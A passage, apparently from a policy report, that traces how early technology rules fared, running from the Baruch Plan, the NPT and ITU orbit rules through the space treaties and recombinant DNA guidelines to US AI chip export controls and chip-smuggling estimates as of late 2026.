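Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. The House foreign affairs committee, in its 1972 introduction to *The Baruch Plan*, called the proposal an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe describe mixed motives. In their account, Baruch wanted to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated, leave room for private companies, and be more than a "messenger boy" for other people's report. They write that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

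If Maddock is right, the episode is a poor test of whether a monopoly makes agreement easier, because nobody was really trying to agree. The episode would still count against the argument for early rules, since a country that expects to keep its lead has little reason to make a sincere offer. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed it. For instance, another historian speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945.

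An agreement in 1946 would also have contained a serious technical mistake. The planners hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in material that would spoil it for bombs but not for power stations. Other scientists and Groves criticised the idea almost immediately, and it never worked as hoped. Some of the best-informed people in the world had helped to write the plan, but they still had the kind of ignorance that Collingridge worried about.

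### What governments built as more countries gained the bomb

The United States first tried secrecy. From 1946 to 1954 it refused to pass on any nuclear technology, a policy Acton calls "develop and deny". By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs anyway. That December, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they accepted checks.

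The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It has become a model for people who want an international AI agency. The IAEA kept the 1946 idea of an expert international body but dropped most of the powers proposed for it. Countries own and run their own plants, and the agency inspects the ones they have agreed to open.

Inspectors rely mainly on what Acton describes as material accountancy. Uranium isn't created or destroyed outside a reactor, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the amount in its product and waste. If some is missing, the country may have diverted it. Measurements are never exact and inspectors can check only a sample, so they can offer statistical confidence but not proof. They worry about small amounts because 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or eight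 kilograms of plutonium, could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting material. People often compare the system to a burglar alarm because it deters by making early discovery likely.

Governments added three more layers to this system.

| Rule | Countries with the bomb | What it reused |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA (1957) | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | An expert international agency, from the 1946 plans |
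| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Those three, France, China and, by most accounts, Israel | IAEA inspection; a sequence in which holders disarm last |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (from 1975) | Those six; India had tested a device | IAEA inspection as a condition of sale; an earlier committee's list of goods |
| Additional Protocol (1997) | Those six, India and Pakistan | The same inspectors, with wider access |

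The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, members may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for this.

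The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection before the nuclear powers disarmed. The Soviet government had rejected much the same order in 1946, when it was asked to accept inspection before the United States disarmed. By 1968 it had its own bomb, and it drafted the treaty with the United States. Both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from third countries, and neither had to give up anything first. China and France, which had the bomb but had not helped draft the treaty, did not join until 1992. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

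In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. The group is not based on a treaty, which made it easier to bring in France. Such a group can be effective because few countries have the most sensitive technology to sell. Acton counts about 110 states that can make some of the non-nuclear parts for a nuclear plant, but only 15 that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. Enrichment technology has still spread by theft, as when Pakistan obtained European centrifuge designs.

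The last set of rules came after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme. Their checks on nuclear material had missed it because they covered only what Iraq declared. The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that countries choose whether to sign, gives inspectors more information and allows them to visit more places and take environmental samples, which may reveal undeclared work. More than 140 countries have an Additional Protocol in force.

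Nuclear rules became stricter as the number of nuclear-armed states rose from one to eight, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for early rules. This seems to be largely because two strong powers with a common interest were better sponsors of the rules than a single power with a frightened rival. Setbacks also helped, since suppliers acted after India's nuclear test and inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

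Even eight holders is a small number. The nuclear case can show that having one holder was worse for rule-making than having a few, but not how hard rule-making would have been with fifty.

### How well the rules have lasted

The treaty's formal rules are about as durable as any in international law. It has about 190 members, and its five weapon states are the same as in 1968. That list is unlikely to change, because an amendment needs the approval of all five, of every other treaty member on the IAEA's board, and of a majority of all members.

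Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its departure in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India. India didn't have to join the treaty or give up its weapons, but it promised to separate its civilian and military plants and put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection. Exporters had set up the group in response to India's test, and it now gave India much of what a treaty member receives. The decision is hard to classify under Krasner's distinction between norms and rules. Defenders of the exemption could say that India had accepted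 more inspection than before, but other countries could conclude that a state that builds the bomb and waits long enough will get an exemption.

The treaty also had something close to a sunset clause. Some of the governments giving up the bomb, including Italy's, had resisted a permanent commitment, so members agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. The decision required only a majority, so no single country could end the treaty by refusing to renew it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

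### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer have them today, and supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty often credit the treaty for this. But Kennedy was warning about how many countries could build the weapons, and many of them may never have wanted to.

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can make the treaty look completely effective even if it changed nothing. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and join a treaty against it, while the 10 that want one stay out. Every member will keep its promise and only non-members will have bombs, but the same countries would have built bombs without the treaty.

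Five countries built nuclear weapons in the 21 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. About five more have done so in the 60 years since: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which dismantled its bombs and then joined the treaty. The pace fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every twelve. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty and then built a bomb. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 2000 that if the treaty itself had prevented proliferation, someone should be able to name a country that held back because of it, and he could think of none.

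In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. This is roughly what one would expect if the treaty mostly attracted countries that had already decided against the bomb.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) addressed this selection problem by using countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. After taking that into account, they still found that members were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons, and concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting their spread. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters, but a general willingness to join treaties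 is only a partial guide to how badly a government wants a bomb. The small number of weapons programmes also limits this study, as it did Kroenig's study of nuclear assistance.

In South Korea's case, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. South Korea was exploring nuclear weapons in the early 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States, which protected it, was pressing it to stop. An American threat to withdraw that protection might have worked without any treaty. But the treaty gave the Americans a standard that most other governments accepted, and after ratification inspectors could check whether South Korea was keeping its word. Nobody knows how many more countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty, but the most plausible view is that it made existing pressures more effective and cheating riskier, and did little to restrain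 governments that were determined to build a bomb and could withstand the consequences.

### The rules in December 2026

Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as members do about every five years. They failed to agree on a final document for the third review in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

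The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, since the treaty stays in force whether or not a conference agrees, and members still voiced general support for it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue: a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East in 2015, a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation in 2022 and Iran in 2026. He thinks such conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes.

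The promise to pursue disarmament has held up less well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its ten-year term could be extended only once, by up to five years, and the two governments had already used that extension. Either government could block a replacement, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended in 1995 despite some members' reluctance. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Russia offered to keep the main limits in place, but the American government wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, the two governments were not in talks.

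In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. They agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), and reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but they set no limits on weapons.

Inspection has largely broken down in Iran, which is still a treaty member. Iran has not let the IAEA into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA needs an unbroken record of where nuclear material is to account for it, and it lost that record for this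 uranium a year and a half ago.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but bombing began that morning. The IAEA now says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Four Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador to the agency replies that this blames the victim for the aggressor's acts, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The old Soviet fear that inspectors could help an enemy choose targets will be hard to dispel in Iran, wherever the attackers actually got their intelligence. Other governments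 may come to share that fear. But refusing inspection is also risky, because a rival that can't see what is happening may assume the worst and attack again.

Iranian members of parliament have drafted several bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are waiting for the leadership to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Leaving would make little immediate difference at the bombed sites, which are not being inspected. It would matter more later, because governments would lose the agreement under which they could try to restore inspections.

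## When later entrants copy the first rules

Parts of the failed 1946 plans served as a template for the nuclear rules of 1957 and later. But two governments facing the same problem may write similar rules independently, so similarity alone doesn't prove copying.

### Telling copying from coincidence

According to *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, political scientists define policy diffusion as a consequence of interdependence, meaning that one government's choice affects another's. If ten countries each ban a poison only because of their own accidents, the ban has spread but not diffused in this sense.

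The best evidence of copying is an arbitrary detail that reappears. Scholars of ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from which, and mapmakers have drawn imaginary streets to catch copiers. In a law, the equivalent is a number, a list or a phrase that could easily have been different. The strength of the evidence follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of copying afterwards = odds before × (chance of the detail if copied / chance if independent)

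Suppose there is an even chance that a later law was copied from an earlier one, and that a copier would keep any given feature 90% of the time. Finding one of the earlier law's features in the later law raises the probability of copying to only 64% if half of independent drafters would have included it anyway, but to 95% if one in twenty would have. Computing thresholds in AI laws are features that few drafters would include independently.

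The 1967 Outer Space Treaty looks like a partial copy by this test. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of "any type of weapons" in Antarctica. The space treaty bans the same things on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and both treaties allow military personnel to do scientific research. The Wikipedia article *Outer Space Treaty* reports that the drafters drew heavily on the Antarctic text.

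Shared details don't prove that one law copied another, because independent drafters often pick the same round numbers, and two laws may both have copied a third. A government may also borrow an idea but rewrite every detail, so the absence of shared details is weak evidence of independence.

### Why governments copy

In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett proposed four ways one country's policies affect another's. They were explaining the spread of free markets and democracy, but the same mechanisms apply to technology rules.

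- Coercion. A powerful state or organisation attaches rewards or penalties to a policy, for instance by making it a condition of a loan.
- Competition. A government copies its economic rivals because it fears losing trade or investment to them.
- Learning. Officials see what a policy achieved elsewhere and change their minds about whether it works.
- Emulation. A government adopts a policy because respected countries have it, with little regard to results.

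How long a copied rule lasts likely depends on why the government copied it. A government that learned from others would likely drop the rule if bad results came in, and one that acted under pressure would likely drop it when the pressure ended. A government that was emulating others could keep the rule in both cases. But several mechanisms often operate together, and the studies that Simmons and colleagues collected found some evidence for each.

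The law professor Anu Bradford described a further route in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The European Union writes strict rules for its own market, and foreign companies then follow them elsewhere without any treaty. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls regularly travelling to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws. Bradford's theory has five conditions:

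1. The market is large enough that companies won't give it up.
2. The government has the expertise and institutions to enforce its rules.
3. It has the political will to make them strict.
4. The rules protect people who can't easily move, such as consumers. Capital can go elsewhere.
5. Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make one version of a product for this market and another for the rest of the world.

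Companies that already follow the strict rule abroad may then ask their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic competitors face the same cost. None of the five conditions requires the rule to be early, so a government with a big market can write a rule late and still see it spread, while one that moves first with a small market may have no followers.

### Radio frequencies and satellite orbits

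Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area can drown each other out, so every country that uses radio has some reason to cooperate. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, keeps an international register of who uses which frequencies. Its first rule for satellites was first come, first served. Under the procedure described in ITU guidance, a government publishes its plans, negotiates with any government whose satellites might suffer interference, and then records the frequencies it will use. Later applicants have to design their systems around the uses already recorded.

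This favoured the countries that already had satellites, especially in geostationary orbit. A satellite in this ring, about 36,000 kilometres above the Equator, orbits once a day, so it appears to stay above one spot. Only a limited number of satellites in the ring can use the same frequency.

Several equatorial countries objected. They met in Bogotá in late 1976 and declared the orbit above their territory a natural resource under their sovereignty (*SPS International Agreements* reprints the text). The United States and others rejected the claim. Developing countries had more success with a more modest demand, that some positions be reserved for them. In 1988 an ITU conference adopted a plan that gives every country a position in the orbit and frequencies it may use whenever it is ready. A similar plan covers satellite broadcasting.

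The latecomers obtained a reserve without taking anything from the early users, whose recorded satellites kept their protection. First come, first served still applies outside the reserve. A reserved position is worth little to a country that can't pay for a satellite.

### Very large constellations

The reserved positions are all in geostationary orbit. Companies now want to put thousands of satellites in low orbits, where each one passes over many countries, and no comparable plan reserves any of that capacity for latecomers.

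In the last week of December 2025, Chinese organisations filed for more than 200,000 satellites, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Two constellations of 96,714 satellites each made up most of the total. Hill notes in *No more room in space?* that the institute behind them had only been registered on 30 December and had no website. IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* reports that American regulators approved another 7,500 satellites for SpaceX's Starlink at about the same time.

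Filing is cheap compared with launching, so governments can claim far more than they will use. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021 on behalf of a start-up. The ITU had tried to limit such claims in 2019 by adopting deployment milestones. An operator has seven years to start using its frequencies. It must then deploy 10% of its satellites within two years, half within five and all within seven, or lose its rights, according to Advanced Television's *China wants 200,000 satellites* (2026). If those deadlines apply to the two big Chinese constellations, their operators need about 19,000 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034 and all 193,428 by the end of 2039. They would have to launch an average of nearly 15,000 a year from now on.

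The milestones will probably remove many paper claims, but slowly, because a filing can complicate other countries' plans for nine years before the first large milestone falls due. They also cover only certain frequency bands and services. In 2024, in the ITU's *Ensuring Frequency Spectrum and Orbit Resources Sustainability in the New Space Era*, the chair of the board that oversees the ITU's radio rules partly blamed the first-come rule for the rush to large constellations. In a related ITU text, he warned that big constellations and many smaller ones together might in effect take over whole frequency bands. Some critics were already urging countries to set up national procedures outside the ITU system.

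Brazil has campaigned for years to end first come, first served in low orbit, arguing that it violates every nation's right of access, Alta Grove reports. A narrower version of the dispute is on the agenda of the ITU's next world conference, in Shanghai in 2027. It concerns a group of high frequencies, between 37.5 and 51.4 gigahertz, that satellite operators have only begun to use. Mchunu (2025), in *Equitable access to FSS in Q/V bands*, set out the positions in December 2025:

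- The United States wants no change. Defenders of the present rule say that it has used the orbit efficiently and that nobody has a workable replacement.
- China and, to some extent, European regulators support preferential treatment for countries that have few or no filings in these bands.
- African countries want a stronger resolution that also takes account of developing countries' special needs. Its supporters don't want another plan with fixed shares.

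Some governments also think the seven-year deadline is unfair to poor countries. A brief by the Uganda Communications Commission (2026) describes the aim as fair access for all countries and protection for existing satellites. Neither the Chinese-backed nor the African proposal would reopen filings that the ITU has already processed, so early filers would keep their advantage if either passed.

China was a latecomer but has made heavy use of the first-come rule. It has copied the behaviour the rule rewards while supporting an exception for countries that arrive later.

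### Three attempts at rules for space

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Outer Space Treaty while they dominated spaceflight. The treaty took most of its content from a 1963 UN declaration, according to Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration*. It leaves space open to every country, forbids anyone to claim territory there and bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

By January 2025 the Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties, according to the UN space office's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). Some joined after learning to launch their own satellites, which China first did in 1970 and India in 1980. The UK Government, one of three governments that keep the treaty's records, received India's ratification in 1982 and China's in 1984. Malaysia, which signed in 1967, ratified in October 2025.

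These countries gave up little by joining the treaty. A state without rockets lost no territory by promising not to claim the Moon, and the two superpowers made the same promise in return. Nuclear latecomers, by contrast, had to forgo a weapon that the leaders kept.

Even so, Colombia revived an old objection when it ratified the treaty in March 2024. It declared that its segment of the geostationary orbit was part of Colombia, as it had claimed at Bogotá 48 years earlier. France, Germany and Britain replied in 2025 that the declaration was incompatible with the treaty and had no legal effect. They still accept Colombia as a party, so both sides can say they are upholding the same text.

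The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further. It called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its parties to set up an international system to manage mining and share the benefits fairly once mining became feasible. The same UN committee had approved the draft by consensus, but only 17 states were parties in January 2025, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

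Making a rule before anyone holds a capacity doesn't help much if everyone can predict whom it will burden. When the Moon Agreement was drafted, no one was mining the Moon or had a business there to protect, so by the argument for early rules it should have been easy. But governments could already guess which countries would be able to mine first and would therefore have to share.

Governments now disagree about how many core space treaties there are. In an April 2026 debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the American and Canadian delegates spoke of four, leaving out the Moon Agreement. Germany, Russia and China spoke of five. The Netherlands, which has joined all five, urged all other countries to do the same.

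The United States has meanwhile promoted a different template. A 2015 American law lets companies own the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Competition seems the most likely reason these laws spread, at least for Luxembourg, which openly wanted to attract space-mining companies. Its law doesn't repeat the American wording, so the evidence for copying is mainly the timing and the motive. Russia told the UN committee that such national laws violate the ban on appropriation.

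The Artemis Accords, first signed by eight countries in October 2020, apply the same reading of the ban to international cooperation. They state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The Accords are not legally binding, and the United States has expanded them through agreements with one partner at a time, according to Wikipedia's *Artemis Accords*. They had 61 signatories at the time of the April debate. Vietnam became the 78th in October, Shaw (2026) reports in *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*.

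Many of these countries have no prospect of mining the Moon soon. Signing the Accords requires little of them and brings them closer to NASA's lunar programme, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that they would keep to the Accords if that meant giving something up. One signatory, Saudi Arabia, did give something up by leaving the Moon Agreement, which it had joined ten years before it signed the Accords in 2022.

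China and Russia have not signed. They are planning a lunar research station with their own partners, so they can develop their own practices on the Moon. But both are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, and Russia's complaint about mining laws relies on the treaty's text.

The EU's proposed Space Act may soon test Bradford's theory. It would set safety and environmental requirements for satellite operators, including foreign ones that serve European customers. The fifth condition seems to hold unusually well here, because the same low-orbit satellite serves Europe for a few minutes and then other regions. An operator can't easily build a cleaner version just for Europe. American officials told the UN committee that they were consulting the EU to avoid duplicate rules, which suggests they expect the law to affect American companies.

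### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Relatively few laboratories could do such work. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists and some from abroad, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

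The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment. Scientists had to comply to keep their NIH funding, but compliance was voluntary for private companies.

Other countries adapted the approach. Britain had started its own review before Asilomar, and it also settled on four levels of containment. But it put trade unionists on its advisory committee, and in 1978 it required companies as well as universities by law to notify the authorities of their experiments. Several other European countries borrowed from the American guidelines, the British ones, or both.

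The four levels are weak evidence of copying, since laboratories already sorted dangerous microbes into several classes. The ten-litre figure is better evidence. The 1976 American guidelines ruled out growing more than ten litres of culture containing recombinant DNA known to make harmful products. In 1990, a European directive gave ten litres or less as its example of small-scale work. Bacteria don't become dangerous at ten litres, so the figure was probably copied, although two committees might choose such a round number separately. Europe removed the figure from its rules in 1998.

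By then the strictest American requirements were long gone. The NIH began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. This was partly because years of work had produced no known disaster, and experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria were safer than people had feared. It was also because biologists and companies worried about falling behind countries with looser rules. Historians such as Susan Wright attribute much of the change to these commercial pressures. The two explanations are hard to separate because, under either one, countries would relax their rules at about the same time.

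The NIH guidelines and the local safety committees they required still exist. The idea of matching precautions to risk has lasted much better than the original judgements about which experiments were risky. Someone worried about Collingridge's dilemma would want roughly this outcome, which happened partly because the NIH could revise its guidelines without a new law or treaty.

### Accepting, bargaining or building a rival

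| Rule | Who wrote it | Who came later | What they kept | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served for satellites | ITU members, when few had satellites | Developing countries; China | Registration and protection of earlier users | Reserved positions; deployment milestones |
| Outer Space Treaty | UN committee led by the two superpowers | More than 100 countries | The full text | Disputes over mining and, for Colombia, orbit |
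| Moon Agreement | The same UN committee | 17 parties in 2025 | Little outside that group | Rival reading of resource rights |
| Artemis Accords | The United States and seven partners | 70 more signatories | The full text, as a non-binding commitment | China and Russia have separate plans |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | American scientists and the NIH | Britain, other European countries | Precautions matched to risk | Legal force, committees, strictness |

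Later entrants accepted the first rules most readily when the rules also restrained the leaders and required newcomers to give up little. The Outer Space Treaty met both conditions for most countries. Scientists outside the United States could also adopt the Asilomar approach without giving up much, because it let them resume their work.

Developing countries bargained over satellite orbits because the rule distributed something scarce and leaving the system would have been worse. A country that ignores the ITU register can jam its neighbours' signals but risks being jammed in return. None of the four mechanisms quite describes this situation, which is closer to the coordination that helps a technical standard survive. The leaders also need the newcomers' cooperation, which gives the newcomers some bargaining power, though so far only over unclaimed capacity.

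A rival set of rules becomes more attractive when a state can get most of the benefits with its own partners. China and Russia can plan a lunar base without the Artemis Accords, but neither could stop radio interference alone. The United States could reject the Moon Agreement for a similar reason, even though it was the leading space power.

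## AI rules written while few could build the strongest models

In October 2022 only a handful of companies could train the strongest AI models, and most of them used chips designed by Nvidia. That month the US government restricted sales of such chips to China, and a year later it required developers to report very large training runs. It made both rules while few companies could train such models, as advocates of early rules recommend. A new president has since taken office. Four years is a short time to judge whether rules last, but these two have already had very different outcomes.

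### From the first chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing for the Commerce Department, released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence for China if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

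Most other countries could still buy advanced chips without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published five days before President Trump took office in January 2025, would have required licences worldwide, with quotas for most countries and exemptions for 18 close partners. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The American chip industry's association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule covered a vast array of mainstream products, including older chips, although BIS had claimed that it covered only "the starkest risks".

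In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months with almost no effect, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that lawyers no longer knew which of its clauses still applied.

Meanwhile the government loosened the older controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China, including Nvidia's H200. The rule limited shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers received.

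### The rule of November 2026

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to BIS (2026).

Its main target is rented computing. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

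BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

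TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is roughly 760 H100s, about 1% of what Cottier and Bye think Huawei's Horinger campus could hold. At 16-bit precision and 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore low enough to rule out most large training runs, but it leaves Chinese firms some room to run finished models abroad.

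Morrison Foerster describes several clauses meant to prevent workarounds to the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which addresses the clustering problem that undermined the computer thresholds of the 1990s. The duty also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers years after it bought the chips, and a supplier can't avoid it by building the chips into a larger foreign product. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

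Recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. The government says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

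The rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licensing system and the control on model weights. It keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, under which American export law applies to a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. Because nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, a chip TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Brazil is subject to American licensing.

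The new rule still resembles the repealed Diffusion Rule. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the Diffusion Rule required some buyers to promise not to pass chips on to other destinations, even by renting out access to them. The Trump administration dropped the quotas but extended the idea that renting out access can count as a transfer.

### Chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rented abroad, which was generally legal at the time.

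The researchers estimated the same quantity in two ways. First, they used indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing outside China, and assumed that these cover perhaps a quarter of the total. Second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China, where trading in restricted chips is legal, by their likely sales. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed.

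Two cases account for almost 90% of the publicly alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list. One involves $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*), and a contractor tied to the company pleaded guilty later that year (Prior 2026, *Super Micro Computer*). The indictment alleges that most of the servers reached China, but explicitly states this for only about $510 million worth.

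The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China, but the company's history suggests how easily a rule based on headquarters can fail. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Megaspeed's ownership moved to a newly registered Singaporean firm three weeks after BIS blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in 2023. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. The US government put it on a trade blacklist only in November 2026.

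Trade statistics offer similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches are common, partly because countries record origins and destinations differently. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) rely more on price in *No Red Flags*. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. They estimate that China now has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, based partly on private data that their company sells.

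The controls seem to have had some effect despite smuggling on this scale. Smuggled chips apparently sold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, a premium at least as large as the one foreigners paid for smuggled British machinery. But the controls still leave a large gap because they apply to exports. A Chinese company can still buy advanced chips in the United States, install them there and use them from China.

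### Two forecasts of the compute gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how different American policies would change the gap in computing power between the United States and China. It compares all AI computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal under which Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the government and Congress withdraw licences for the H200 and strictly enforce the rules on smuggling and renting. Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless the illegal routes are closed.

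| American policy | US lead, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

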